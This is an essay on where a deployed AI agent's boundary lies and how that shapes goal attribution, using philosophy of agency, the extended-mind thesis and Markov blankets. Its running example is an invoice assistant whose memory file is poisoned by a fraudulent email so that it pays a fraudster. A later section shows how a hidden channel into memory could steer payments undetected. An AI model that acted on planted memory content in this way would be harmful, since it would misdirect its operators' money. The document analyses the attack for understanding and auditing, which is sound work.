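# Where an AI Agent Ends, and Why Its Boundary Matters for Attributing Goals

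## What a deployed AI agent is made of, and why its limits are unclear

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing actions and responding to their results with little direction from people. Most agents that businesses now use contain a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The model cannot send an email or move money by itself. Other software turns its text into actions, and people configure, instruct or check the system. "The agent" can therefore mean the model, the model with its software, or a larger system that also includes people. Any account of what an agent was trying to do depends on which meaning is used.

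Suppose a small building firm uses an AI assistant to pay its invoices. The assistant's core is a language model. A scaffold of ordinary software assembles the model's input, runs the steps in order and blocks any payment above £1,000. A memory file holds notes from earlier work, including each supplier's bank details. A payment tool, which is a program the model can call, sends money from the firm's account. A sub-agent, which is a second language model with its own short instructions, reads and summarises incoming mail. A clerk must approve each payment before the tool sends it.

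One Monday a fraudster posing as the firm's timber supplier emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. The sub-agent summarises the message and the scaffold saves the new account number in the memory file. On Thursday the fraudster sends an invoice for £940. The model receives the invoice and the memory file, and outputs a request to pay £940 to the account on file. The sum is under the limit, so the scaffold passes the request to the clerk. The clerk sees a familiar name and clicks "approve", and the tool sends the money.

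It is unclear who or what paid the fraudster, and with what goal. The clerk released the money with a click but never saw Monday's email. The model picked the payee, but it relied on an account number that other components had supplied. One could also say that the firm paid, through the clerk, the model and the other components together. The clerk was trying to clear a queue, while the firm was trying to buy timber. None of the parts had the goal of enriching a fraudster, though together they did what someone with that goal would have wanted.

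### The parts and the loop that joins them

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides a deployed AI agent into a "predictive core" (the model), an orchestration layer (most of the scaffold) and tools. When a text request arrives, the scaffold composes a prompt from the request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and specifies an action. The scaffold parses that specification, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This cycle repeats until the scaffold's stopping rule ends it.

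Every interaction with the outside world in this loop happens outside the model, and so does much of the control. The scaffold contains the permissions, the memory format, and the rules for retrying after an error and for stopping. The model gets information about these only when the scaffold writes it into the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the £1,000 limit, the model may well request £5,000, and the scaffold will then block the request.

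The "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the model and this engineered control. The name alludes to Descartes' division of mind from body, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* uses it as a label for a software design, without making a metaphysical claim. Brains have no such cut, because the parts that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that move muscles and store memories.

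Terms for the software around a language model vary. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools and memory. Both can be called the scaffold here, since the distinction does not affect the question of boundaries. More importantly, they count a system as an agent only if it has a loop of planning, acting and observing. By that definition, a language model alone is not an agent.

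Real scaffolds vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools and used seven different strategies for shortening the record of past steps when it grew too long. Aider, the agent with no tools, relies on the user to navigate the code, a job that other agents give to the model. Some scaffolds also present a sub-agent to the main model as another tool. In the invoice assistant, the main model would receive text from the mail-reading sub-agent much as it would from a search engine, even though a second language model had produced it.

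This variety makes it hard to say which part is responsible for a given behaviour. As Rombaut points out, earlier studies of how coding agents behave ran different agents on different models, so nobody can tell from them whether a difference came from the scaffold or the model. (Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model do better.)

The division of labour also shifts over time. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how this moves control into the model, as choosing tools, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors become learned habits rather than written rules. The interface may remain, but less and less depends on it. Suppose training left the firm's model with a strong tendency never to request more than £1,000. The scaffold's check would then rarely block a request, and an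 observer of the payments could not tell which limit was at work. The operator, the firm that configures and runs the assistant, could change the scaffold's limit in a minute, but changing the learned one would take more training.

### Four conditions of agency

A list of parts does not settle which of them make up the agent. For that one needs some account of what an agent is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions, drawn largely from thinking about living cells. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split the last of them in two, which gives four:

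1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the activity comes from the system, and outside forces do not simply push it about.
3. Normativity: the system has goals or norms, so that what it does can succeed or fail.
4. Adaptivity: the system steers what it does, in light of what reaches it, towards those goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues test their conditions on simple cases. A bacterium that swims towards food meets them all. A person with Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the tremor is not an action because it is not governed by any norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's own norms, but the warming is not the kitten's action because the mother is its source.

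The kitten also shows why the other conditions depend on the first. The mother counts as an outside source of warmth only because the boundary is drawn around the kitten. If the mother and litter were treated as one system, the warmth would come from inside it. Accordingly, Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition for the rest, and Abel and colleagues treat the other three conditions as dependent on the choice of boundary.

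The invoice assistant behaves the same way under this test. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, it is doubtful that the model is the source of the payment, since it emitted text and the tool moved the money. It is also doubtful that the model adapts. Its weights, the numbers that training fixes, were the same on Thursday as on Monday, and the same prompt would have drawn the same response on either day, apart from some randomness. If the boundary also includes the memory file, the system does adapt, because Monday's message leads it to pay a different account on Thursday. Including the scaffold adds a norm, the £1,000 ceiling, that the model may lack entirely.

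Researchers disagree about whether an agent sets its own boundary or an observer does. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a genuine agent marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. On their view, a robot's unity comes from its chassis and its designers' purposes. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent in need of another observer, and so on without end. By their standard, the invoice assistant fails the first condition, because engineers decided how to connect its parts and nothing in the assistant maintains those connections. Abel and colleagues hold instead that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries and that an observer has to choose one.

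The regress argument shows only that some agents must define their own boundaries without help, not that every agent must, and the engineers can fill that role. The presence of a person does not rule out a wide boundary either. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* observes that the original three conditions do not mention being alive, and argues that accounts of this family can recognise autonomous agents that contain humans. On that view, the clerk could be part of such an agent.

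### Attributing goals

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting a system's behaviour by saying what it is trying to bring about. The standard account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose three ways of approaching a system are summarised by Abel and colleagues. Someone taking the physical stance predicts behaviour from physical properties, such as the voltages in a chip. Someone taking the design stance relies on what the system was designed to do, and so predicts that the scaffold will block a £5,000 payment because a programmer wrote it to. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true.

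The intentional stance is justified when it is useful. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill doesn't help us predict its path, because gravity alone predicts it just as well. The stance is useful for the invoice assistant. We can predict Thursday's payment from one sentence, "It wants to pay the timber supplier and believes that this is the supplier's account," whereas a physical description would involve trillions of arithmetical operations.

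But the observer first has to choose what to apply the stance to. The belief about the account number was in the memory file. Half an hour before the invoice arrived, no prompt had been composed yet, and the model did not contain the number. So the explanation works for the model and file together but is false of the model alone.

### The stick and the notebook

The problem is much older than language models. The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person holding a stick, which Abel and colleagues take from a 1967 memoir of him. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of how the person acts and observes, or it can be another object in the room. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether a blind man's self begins at the tip of his stick, at the handle, or halfway up. In a passage that appears in The New Atlantis' *The Blind Man's Stick*, he answered that the question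 is nonsense, because any line across the stick cuts the circuit that explains how the man walks.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, turned such examples into an argument. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and walks there too. Otto uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before recalling it, he believed it before looking it up. Twin Otto's brain and body are identical to Otto's, but he goes to 51st Street because his notebook gives that address, so the difference between the two men's beliefs comes entirely from their notebooks.

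Clark and Chalmers treat reliable access as the test of whether a notebook is part of a person's mind. One objection is that a notebook is too easy to take away, and that the real mind is whatever a person carries everywhere. They reply that brains also fail, when a person is asleep or drunk. They list four features that make Otto's notebook count: he rarely acts without consulting it, its contents are easy to get at, he endorses them automatically, and he consciously endorsed them at some time in the past. They consider the fourth debatable.

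The assistant's memory file has the first three features if the scaffold puts it into every prompt and the model makes requests based on it without further checks. The false number lacks the fourth, past endorsement, because nobody who knew the supplier ever vouched for it. Clark and Chalmers ask in passing whether Otto would believe what a tampered notebook said, but decline to give a general answer. If past endorsement is necessary for belief, the fraudster merely misled the assistant, which never believed the number, but if the other three features are enough, the fraudster planted a belief in it.

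The parallel with Otto has a limit. Without his notebook, he still has desires, legs and most of his mind. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that an AI agent's external parts include functions that people usually consider central to cognition, such as memory and action selection. An agent without its scaffold can only turn one piece of text into another. That strengthens the case for a wide boundary, but dependence alone cannot determine where to draw it, since the assistant would be equally helpless without the bank or the electricity supply.

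### Causal graphs, conditional independence and intervention

Formal work on boundaries tries to replace these intuitions with tests that use a few ideas from statistics. One is the causal graph, a diagram in which each box stands for something that can vary and each arrow for a direct influence. For example, a graph might have three boxes: Mail (whether a fraudulent email arrived this week), Memory (whether the account number on file is true or false) and Payment (whether money went to a fraudster). One arrow runs from Mail to Memory and another from Memory to Payment.

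Suppose that over 100 weeks a fraudulent email arrives in 10. In 8 of those the false number ends up in the file, and at no other time. The clerk catches 2 of the 8, so 6 payments go astray. Mail and Payment are clearly related: the fraudster gets paid in 6 of the 10 weeks with an email and in none of the other 90. But look only at the 92 weeks in which the file was correct. In 2 of them a fraudulent email arrived, in 90 it did not, and no money went astray in either group. Once the state of the file is known, news about the mail adds nothing. Mail and Payment are conditionally independent given Memory, or in symbols:

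$$P(\text{Payment} \mid \text{Memory}, \text{Mail}) = P(\text{Payment} \mid \text{Memory})$$

This holds only if Mail affects Payment solely through the file. If the clerk also reads the mailbox, and approves payments more readily after seeing a message about new bank details, then a third arrow runs directly from Mail to Payment and the file no longer screens one off from the other. A Markov blanket extends the idea of screening off from a single variable to a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Some theorists propose it as the boundary of an agent.

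An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. An auditor who finds the false number in the file can conclude that a fraudulent email arrived that week, but one who types it in as a test learns nothing about the mail, so the chance that such an email arrived stays at 10 in 100. The chance of a payment to the fraudster is 6 in 8 either way. Changing the file affects only what comes after it in the graph. Observation cannot always establish that order, because a chain with both arrows reversed would show the same pattern of conditional independence.

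Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate how little observation may reveal about agency by comparing a person who falls off a cliff with one who dives from it into the sea. Gravity and air govern both bodies for nearly the whole descent, and it would be hard to tell the two apart using statistical measures of influence, yet only the dive is an action. They attribute the difference to the diver's muscles, which in a split second at the edge changed the conditions under which body and surroundings interact. An intervention would expose this difference. If the diver could see beforehand that the water had been drained, they would stay on the cliff, while the person who slips would still fall.

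## The Markov blanket as a proposed boundary

Statisticians first used the Markov blanket to decide which variables they could ignore when making a prediction. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later proposed it as the boundary of living things, and philosophers then used it to argue about where a mind ends.

### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its arrows point to. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once you know the states of everything in the blanket, no other variable in the graph helps you predict the variable inside it.

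Here is a slightly larger graph of the invoice assistant:

$$\text{Mail} \to \text{Memory} \to \text{Request} \leftarrow \text{Invoice}$$
$$\text{Request} \to \text{Payment} \leftarrow \text{Clerk}, \qquad \text{Payment} \to \text{Balance}$$

Request is whether the model asks for a payment, Clerk is whether the clerk is at work that day, and Balance is what the firm has left in the bank. Request's parents are Memory and Invoice, its child is Payment, and Payment's other parent is Clerk. Those four variables form Request's Markov blanket. Mail and Balance are outside it, because Mail matters only through the file and Balance only reflects whether the money went out.

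Clerk belongs in the blanket because the clerk's attendance, which has no effect on what the model requests, becomes informative about the request once you know whether a payment went out. Suppose that, for a given invoice and file, the model requests payment half the time, and that the clerk is at work on half of all days and approves every request. If no payment went out today, three cases are equally likely: no request with the clerk in, no request with the clerk away, and a request with the clerk away. The chance that the model made a request is therefore one in three. It drops to zero if you learn that the clerk was in, and rises to one in two if you learn that the clerk was away.

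A variable can have many blankets, because adding another variable to a blanket leaves it a blanket. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (Clark, 2017) notes that Pearl used the name "Markov boundary" for a blanket that would stop being one if any variable were removed. Neither definition refers to agents, and Balance has a Markov boundary too, consisting of Payment alone.

### Friston's four kinds of state

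*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) applies the definition to physical things that change over time. Friston divides the world, relative to a given thing, into four kinds of state. For a cell, the internal states are those of its interior and the external states those of its surroundings. The blanket between them contains sensory states, which the surroundings influence directly, and active states, which they do not influence directly. Friston's examples are the cell's surface for the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it for the active states.

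Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, write the division as a set of equations that fix what each kind of state may respond to:

| State | What may influence it directly | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal | external |
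| Internal (μ) | sensory, active, internal | external |

If the random disturbances to the different kinds of state are independent of one another, these rules guarantee a blanket. Once the histories of the sensory and active states are known, the internal and external histories are independent:

$$P(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = P(\eta \mid s, a)\,P(\mu \mid s, a)$$

The rules constrain how one can divide the invoice assistant. Suppose the model's calculations are the internal states, the prompt is the sensory state, the model's request is the active state, and the clerk and the bank are external. The model's output reaches its next prompt, which the rules allow because an active state can change a sensory one. Now suppose the payment is the active state instead. The clerk's click changes the payment directly, but the rules don't allow an external state to change an active one directly. So either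 only the request counts as the active state, or the clerk belongs inside the boundary.

Friston attached a much larger claim to this division, the free energy principle: things that persist behave as if they were inferring the causes of what reaches their boundary. His argument starts from a system that settles into a stable long-run pattern, so that each state has a probability *p*, the share of time the system spends in it. On average, and apart from some circling, such a system drifts from less probable states towards more probable ones. The internal and active states take part in this drift although nothing external acts on them directly. Yet which of their states are probable depends on what is going on outside. They therefore move as if they had an estimate of things they cannot reach. Free energy puts this into one quantity:

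$$F = -\ln p(s, a, \mu) + D_{KL}\big[\,q(\eta \mid \mu)\;\|\;p(\eta \mid s, a)\,\big]$$

The first term is large when the thing is in a state it rarely occupies. The second measures how far *q* is from the best estimate of the outside world that the blanket permits, where *q* is the estimate an observer reads into the internal states. This distance is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the first term, and a thing that keeps *F* low also stays among its usual states.

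The "as if" matters. De Vries, an engineer who wants to build robots on this principle, grants in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) that reading internal states as estimates "is not forced by the dynamics themselves". Sandved-Smith and Da Costa likewise distinguish having a blanket, which a planet does on their definition, from having internal states that track the outside world. A blanket alone therefore marks the boundary of a thing without showing that it is an agent, and most things are not.

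### The simulated soup

*Life as we know it* includes a simulation meant to show that blankets arise without anyone putting them there. Friston started with 128 particles, which he compares to large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" values that fluctuated chaotically. A particle's chemistry responded to the average chemistry of all particles within one unit of it. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their chemistry was synchronised, while a general pull towards the centre kept them together. Coupling by distance is normally mutual, so to let some influences run one way, Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped their chemistry from affecting their neighbours.

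He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds, by which time the particles had stopped flying apart and were jostling in a loose cluster. He then recorded which particles had influenced which at any point in the last 256 seconds. The record is a matrix *A* with one row and one column per particle, in which column *i* marks the particles that particle *i* influenced, its children. From this he computed a second matrix:

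$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A$$

The three terms identify a node's children, its parents and the parents of its children, so *B* is Pearl's definition in matrix form. For Request in the graph above, the first term gives Payment, the second gives Memory and Invoice, and the third adds Clerk.

*B* determines the blanket of any group of particles, but someone has to choose the group first. Friston used the principal eigenvector of *B*, which scores each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most densely interconnected cluster. He labeled the eight highest-scoring particles internal and used *B* to find their blanket, which contained 38 particles. The remaining 82 were outside. He called a blanket particle sensory if outside particles influenced it and active if they did not.

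The result looked something like a cell. The eight internal particles sat close together, surrounded by the blanket, and the active particles supported the sensory ones. The particles that could not influence others had all ended up at the periphery. Friston then ran two tests on this structure.

For the first, Friston asked whether the chemistry of the internal particles predicted the movements of the 82 particles outside. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the outside record reversed in time, which destroys any real link. Five outside particles scored above the highest value in the control. He estimates the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 2,000. The particle furthest away was predicted best. He concedes that the result doesn't show whether the inside was registering outside events or helping to cause them.

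In the second test, Friston silenced the chemistry of the internal, sensory or active particles and ran the soup for another 512 seconds. The structure held its shape when left alone, but each kind of damage broke it up. When he silenced the active particles, for instance, they were soon expelled and the sensory particles moved into the interior. This is better evidence of a real unit than the blanket alone, because it concerns what holds the structure together. But Friston compared the damaged soup with an undamaged one and does not report silencing an equally large group elsewhere, so we cannot tell from this test whether this grouping matters more than others he could have drawn.

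Friston also chose the number eight. He could have used *B* just as easily to find a different blanket, around twelve internal particles or around eight from another part of the soup. He accepts that a system can have many blankets and says he studied the principal one.

### Where a mind ends

The dispute about Otto's notebook depended on how reliable his access to it was, and people's intuitions about that differ. The Markov blanket seemed to offer a firmer criterion. *Multiscale integration* (2019) presents it as a principled account of what belongs to a system and what does not, for cells and human beings alike. If that is right, one could determine where the mind stops by measuring which states depend on which.

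In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish a "Pearl blanket", a feature of a statistician's model, from a "Friston blanket", a real boundary in the world. They object to treating the first as if it were the second. The philosopher Marco Facchin argues that using blankets to settle where the mind ends is circular. The three positions below all treat a Markov blanket as a real boundary.

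The philosopher Jakob Hohwy draws the tightest boundary. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (Hohwy 2017) identifies the agent with a model of the world made up of the internal states. Sensory states are the model's parents and active states are its children. The model predicts its sensory input, and each successful prediction is evidence for the model, much as a galaxy's redshift is evidence for the motion that explains it. The agent has to infer everything beyond the blanket. If an evil demon produced exactly the same sensory input as the ordinary world does, the agent could not tell the difference. In a passage that Clark quotes, Hohwy says the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement are delivered. This places the rest of the body and Otto's notebook outside the mind. In a forthcoming book, *The self-evidencing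 agent*, Hohwy still describes the mind's activity as "blanketed behind our sensory organs".

Clark, who invented Otto with David Chalmers, accepts the mathematics but denies that it singles out the brain as the mind's boundary. He argues that organisms are made of blankets inside blankets, and that which of them matters depends on what we want to explain. In one experiment he cites, Botox stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket restates, without answering, the question of whether the facial movement was part of their thinking or only an input to it.

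Clark also replies to Hohwy's reasons for leaving notebooks out of the mind. Hohwy doubted that a notebook does any predicting. Clark answers that a part need not do what the whole does. For example, some birds swallow stones to grind their food, and the stones help keep the bird alive while doing very little themselves. Hohwy also objected that a notebook would lie outside one boundary, as a thing the brain represents, and inside another, as part of the mind, so there would be two overlapping agents. Clark considers this normal for boundaries. Spectacles are part of how their owner sees, but when they go missing they become an object to look for.

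Hohwy's remaining reason is that, although a man with a gun may deal with a tiger better than a man without one, the organism without such tools is most likely the system that keeps its prediction errors low over a lifetime. Clark replies that a caterpillar's body, diet and senses all change when it becomes a butterfly, so no single blanket lasts its whole life. He concludes that an agent is a process that keeps remaking its boundary. This view still needs a way to decide which blanket today continues yesterday's. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, finds the same gap in Friston's proposal, which picks out a blanket at one time but has no rule for matching it to a later one.

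In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Hohwy's long-run test to argue against him. They argue that what counts as an error for a creature depends on its body and the surroundings it develops in, so the blanket should go around whatever keeps errors low over that creature's life. For a spider, that includes the web, which it maintains and uses to sense prey. For Otto, it includes the notebook, because without it his expectations about where things are would keep failing. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, they conclude that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes parts of the environment. They are more ambitious than Clark because they want a criterion that determines where the boundary lies, whereas he lets that depend on the purposes of whoever is asking.

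They seem to have a stronger case than Hohwy on the long-run test, because Otto's notebook has been in use for years, unlike a gun fired once at a tiger. The same test would separate the invoice assistant's memory file, which shapes every payment, from a web page that it looks up once. But the blanket formula can't draw these distinctions without the test of long-run error, because it gives a blanket both for Otto's brain alone and for his brain and notebook together.

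### Blankets inside blankets, and around groups

Friston's example of nesting is an animal, whose blanket encloses those of its organs, which in turn enclose those of cells and their nuclei. He suggests that living things may be the ones whose blankets vary least, since an organism's surface changes slowly compared with what lies on either side of it. He admits that this criterion is not sufficient, because a petrified stone varies even less.

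Nesting also runs upwards. De Vries sets out when several agents count as one larger agent with a blanket of its own. He sorts each member's sensory and active states into those that face the world beyond the group and those that face other members. The outward-facing states of all the members together form the group's blanket. Everything else becomes internal to the group: the members' own internal states, their inward-facing sensory and active states, and whatever carries influence between them. In the notation above, for members numbered *i*:

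$$\text{blanket} = \{s_i^{\text{out}}, a_i^{\text{out}}\}, \qquad \text{internal} = \{\mu_i, s_i^{\text{in}}, a_i^{\text{in}}, \eta_i^{\text{in}}\}$$

In the invoice assistant, the two members could be the sub-agent and the main model, with the memory file carrying influence between them. The false account number comes from outside if the blanket is drawn around the main model alone. With a blanket around both members, the number is already inside on Monday, and the group's sensory surface is the mailbox that received the fraudster's email.

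De Vries sets three conditions. Members must influence each other only through their blankets, each must settle faster than influence passes between them, and the group must have a stable long-run pattern of its own. The assistant plausibly meets the first two, since the two models exchange only text and each finishes its calculations before the other reads the result. The third is less certain because the firm can reconfigure the software at any time. De Vries offers a theoretical case without benchmark comparisons, so how often real groups of AI agents meet these conditions is still an open question.

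### A channel the auditor missed

A small calculation shows what a blanket test can find in a system like the invoice assistant. Before paying for timber, the assistant checks whether the timber has arrived. Call this fact *W*, and suppose that yes and no are equally likely. A delivery-tracking tool gives a reading *S* that matches *W* 90% of the time. The model's internal state *M* copies *S* and determines whether the model requests payment.

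An auditor wants to know whether the tool reading is the model's whole sensory surface. If it is, then *M* should reveal nothing further about *W* to someone who already knows *S*. The standard measure is conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning *M* reduces the remaining uncertainty *H* about *W*:

$$I(M; W \mid S) = H(W \mid S) - H(W \mid M, S)$$

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Knowing *S* leaves a 10% chance of error, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Since *M* repeats *S*, learning *M* as well removes none of that uncertainty, so the shared information is 0 bits.

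Now add a channel the auditor does not know about. The clerk looks in the yard and records in the memory file whether the timber is there. This note *N* is always right. In a random half of runs the model copies the note instead of the tool reading. Take 1,000 runs in which the tool reading is "arrived":

| | Timber there | Timber not there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model state "arrived" | 900 | 50 | 950 |
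| Model state "not arrived" | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The tool is wrong in 100 of these runs, and in half of those the model has followed the note. So in the 50 runs where the model's state contradicts the tool, the auditor can be certain that the timber is missing. In the other 950, the chance that it is missing falls from 10% to 50 in 950, or about 5.3%, which leaves 0.297 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over all the runs, the remaining uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.297, or 0.283 bits, and

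$$I(M; W \mid S) = 0.469 - 0.283 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Runs in which the tool reading is "not arrived" give the same figure by symmetry. The model's state now carries information about the yard that did not come through the tool, so the tool reading is not a complete blanket. If the auditor adds the note to the blanket, the shared information returns to 0, because the note shows whether the timber is there and *M* adds no further information. This would hold even if the clerk sometimes made mistakes, since *M* depends only on the reading, the note and a random choice between them.

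An overlooked channel therefore moves the boundary. From the 0.19 bits, the auditor can infer that something else is getting in, but not what it is or where to look. A result of 0 would not rule out an overlooked channel. If the clerk had always copied the tool reading into the file without visiting the yard, *M* and *W* would have shared no information given *S*, and the auditor would have missed a channel through which anyone able to edit the file could steer payments.

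The test also does not determine which side of the boundary the file is on. The result is 0 bits whether the auditor treats the note as a sensory state of the model, or counts the file as internal and treats the clerk's typing as the sensory state.

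## Can a Markov blanket pick out an agent? Objections and replies

A Markov blanket separates variables, but someone still has to decide which of them belong to the agent. Bruineberg and colleagues think much of the literature on blankets and minds overlooks this choice. The thirty-five commentaries published with their 2022 article showed that even Friston's past co-authors disagree about what a blanket is.

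### From the map to the territory

Bruineberg and colleagues compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which exist only on the map. Friston blankets are supposed to be like the mountains it shows, which are also on the ground.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses Friston's simulated soup to trace the move from a blanket in a model to a blanket in the system itself. The example involves the real primordial soup, a simplified computer model of it, and a table of which particles in the model influenced which. Friston found a blanket in the table, labelled the model's particles to match, and then described the system itself as having a blanket. Each step needs a reason to think that a feature of the description is also a feature of the thing described.

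Bruineberg and colleagues consider three such reasons. A literalist holds that the world simply is a network of probabilistic networks, so blankets are among its parts. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries, and so must explain why one model of a system is the right one to read them from. An instrumentalist claims only that modelling the world this way is useful, which is easy to defend but can't establish whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. They conclude that anyone who draws a realist conclusion from a blanket needs premises that the mathematics does not supply.

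Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of blanket, which Pearl applied to fixed sets of variables and Friston to systems that change over time. Ramstead compares this to the number 1, which is the same number whether we treat it as a natural number or a real number, even though there are no natural numbers between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers. Friston also says in his commentary that Pearl's blanket and his own are the same thing in different settings.

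The comparison with numbers supports the critics at least as much. A proof that no integer lies between 1 and 2 doesn't apply to real numbers. Similarly, the success of blankets in statistics doesn't show that they mark the boundaries of things that change over time. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Pearl blanket is just a statement of conditional independence, and that a Friston blanket adds assumptions about which states can influence which and about the system's long-run behaviour.

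Ramstead also denies that the free energy principle makes any metaphysical claim. He regards the principle as physics and scientific models as useful fictions. On his view, a blanket is a scientist's model of a boundary, and evidence can improve that model. Yet *Multiscale integration*, on which he was lead author, called its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". Friston says in his commentary that blankets model the actual boundaries of living systems, whatever one thinks of scientific models in general. So whether the memory file is really part of the invoice assistant is a question about the world on Friston's account, but a question about how good a model is on Ramstead's.

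In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but would replace the sharp division with a continuum. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenient tool and then add mechanisms to the model, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. Each addition makes the model a more specific description of real causes. For the invoice assistant, one end of the continuum might be a table of correlations between emails and payments, and the other a model that includes the code the scaffold uses to write to the memory file.

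This is a fair description of how modelling works, and Bruineberg and colleagues welcome the idea of a spectrum, but it doesn't remove their worry. An auditor who has the code can use it to predict what would happen if a programmer deleted a line. That prediction would be just as good if nobody had computed a blanket.

### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, and a third person could move the leg by kicking it. As a graph:

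$$\text{Doctor's intention} \to \text{Hammer} \to \text{Neurons} \leftarrow \text{Command} \leftarrow \text{Patient's intention}$$
$$\text{Neurons} \to \text{Movement} \leftarrow \text{Kick}$$

Command is the signal from the patient's brain, and Kick is the third person's kick. Suppose Command is the internal state. Its parent is Patient's intention, its child is Neurons, and the other parent of Neurons is Hammer. So the doctor's hammer is in the patient's blanket.

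Statistically, the hammer belongs in the command's blanket for the same reason that the clerk belongs in the blanket of the model's request. Once we know that the neurons fired, we can learn something about the command by finding out whether the hammer struck. If it didn't, the command must have made them fire. Without the hammer, the remaining variables would lack this information about the command, so they would no longer be a blanket.

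By Friston's rules, the hammer counts as a sensory state because an external state, the doctor's intention, influences it. That would make the hammer part of the patient's sensory surface, but nobody would call it part of the patient. Choosing Neurons as the internal state doesn't help, because the blanket then includes Kick, which makes another person's foot one of the patient's active states.

The same problem arises with the invoice assistant. If the blanket were the agent's surface, that surface would include the clerk and anyone else whose decisions combined with the assistant's to produce a result.

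Rainer Spiegel's commentary objects that the example gets the physiology wrong, because the real reflex passes through a single connection in the spinal cord and involves no intention by the patient. Removing that intention, the command and the other person's kick leaves a simple chain in which the doctor's intention is external, the hammer sensory, the neurons internal and the movement active. Spiegel finds nothing odd in this, but he adds that counterintuitive boundaries would return in a fuller graph that included the muscle and the hormonal disorders that alter reflexes.

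Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Spiegel's version is more correct. This weakens their argument only slightly, because people also kick on purpose, and any graph that covers both kinds of kick has two causes acting on the neurons.

### Someone has to choose the inside

Researchers have to choose what a Markov blanket surrounds before they can compute it. Friston, for example, first had to pick eight particles. A biologist could divide a cell into five arbitrary pieces and find a blanket for each, and the formula would give no reason to prefer the membrane to the edges of those pieces.

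The result also depends on how finely the model divides the world. The hammer stretches a muscle, and a sensor in the muscle signals to the neurons in the spinal cord. If we add the sensor to the graph between Hammer and Neurons, the sensor takes the hammer's place in the blanket and the hammer moves outside. This boundary is more sensible, but we moved it by adding detail to the graph, without any change in the patient.

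Even a very detailed model doesn't give the true boundary, because there is always a cause still closer to the inside. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who traced the causes inward from the eye to the chemicals at the nearest synapse and the ions at the last gate. Likewise, the invoice assistant's sensory state could be the email, the prompt that quotes it, or the numbers that software converts the prompt into.

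A modeller also has to decide which influences count. The particles in Friston's soup affected one another both mechanically and electrochemically, but he built his table from the electrochemical influences alone. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different table.

Friston agrees that no blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes blankets arbitrary, since there can be many ways of carving nature at its joints. The philosopher Mark Sprevak develops this reply in his commentary, arguing that no theory of agents should be expected to give a single boundary. People, brain regions, cells and nations can all count as agents, and their boundaries nest and cross, so one must first decide what sort of agent one is looking for. Sprevak compares a blanket to an average. A person's average coffee consumption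 is a fact about that person, even though someone must first decide how to represent coffee consumption as numbers.

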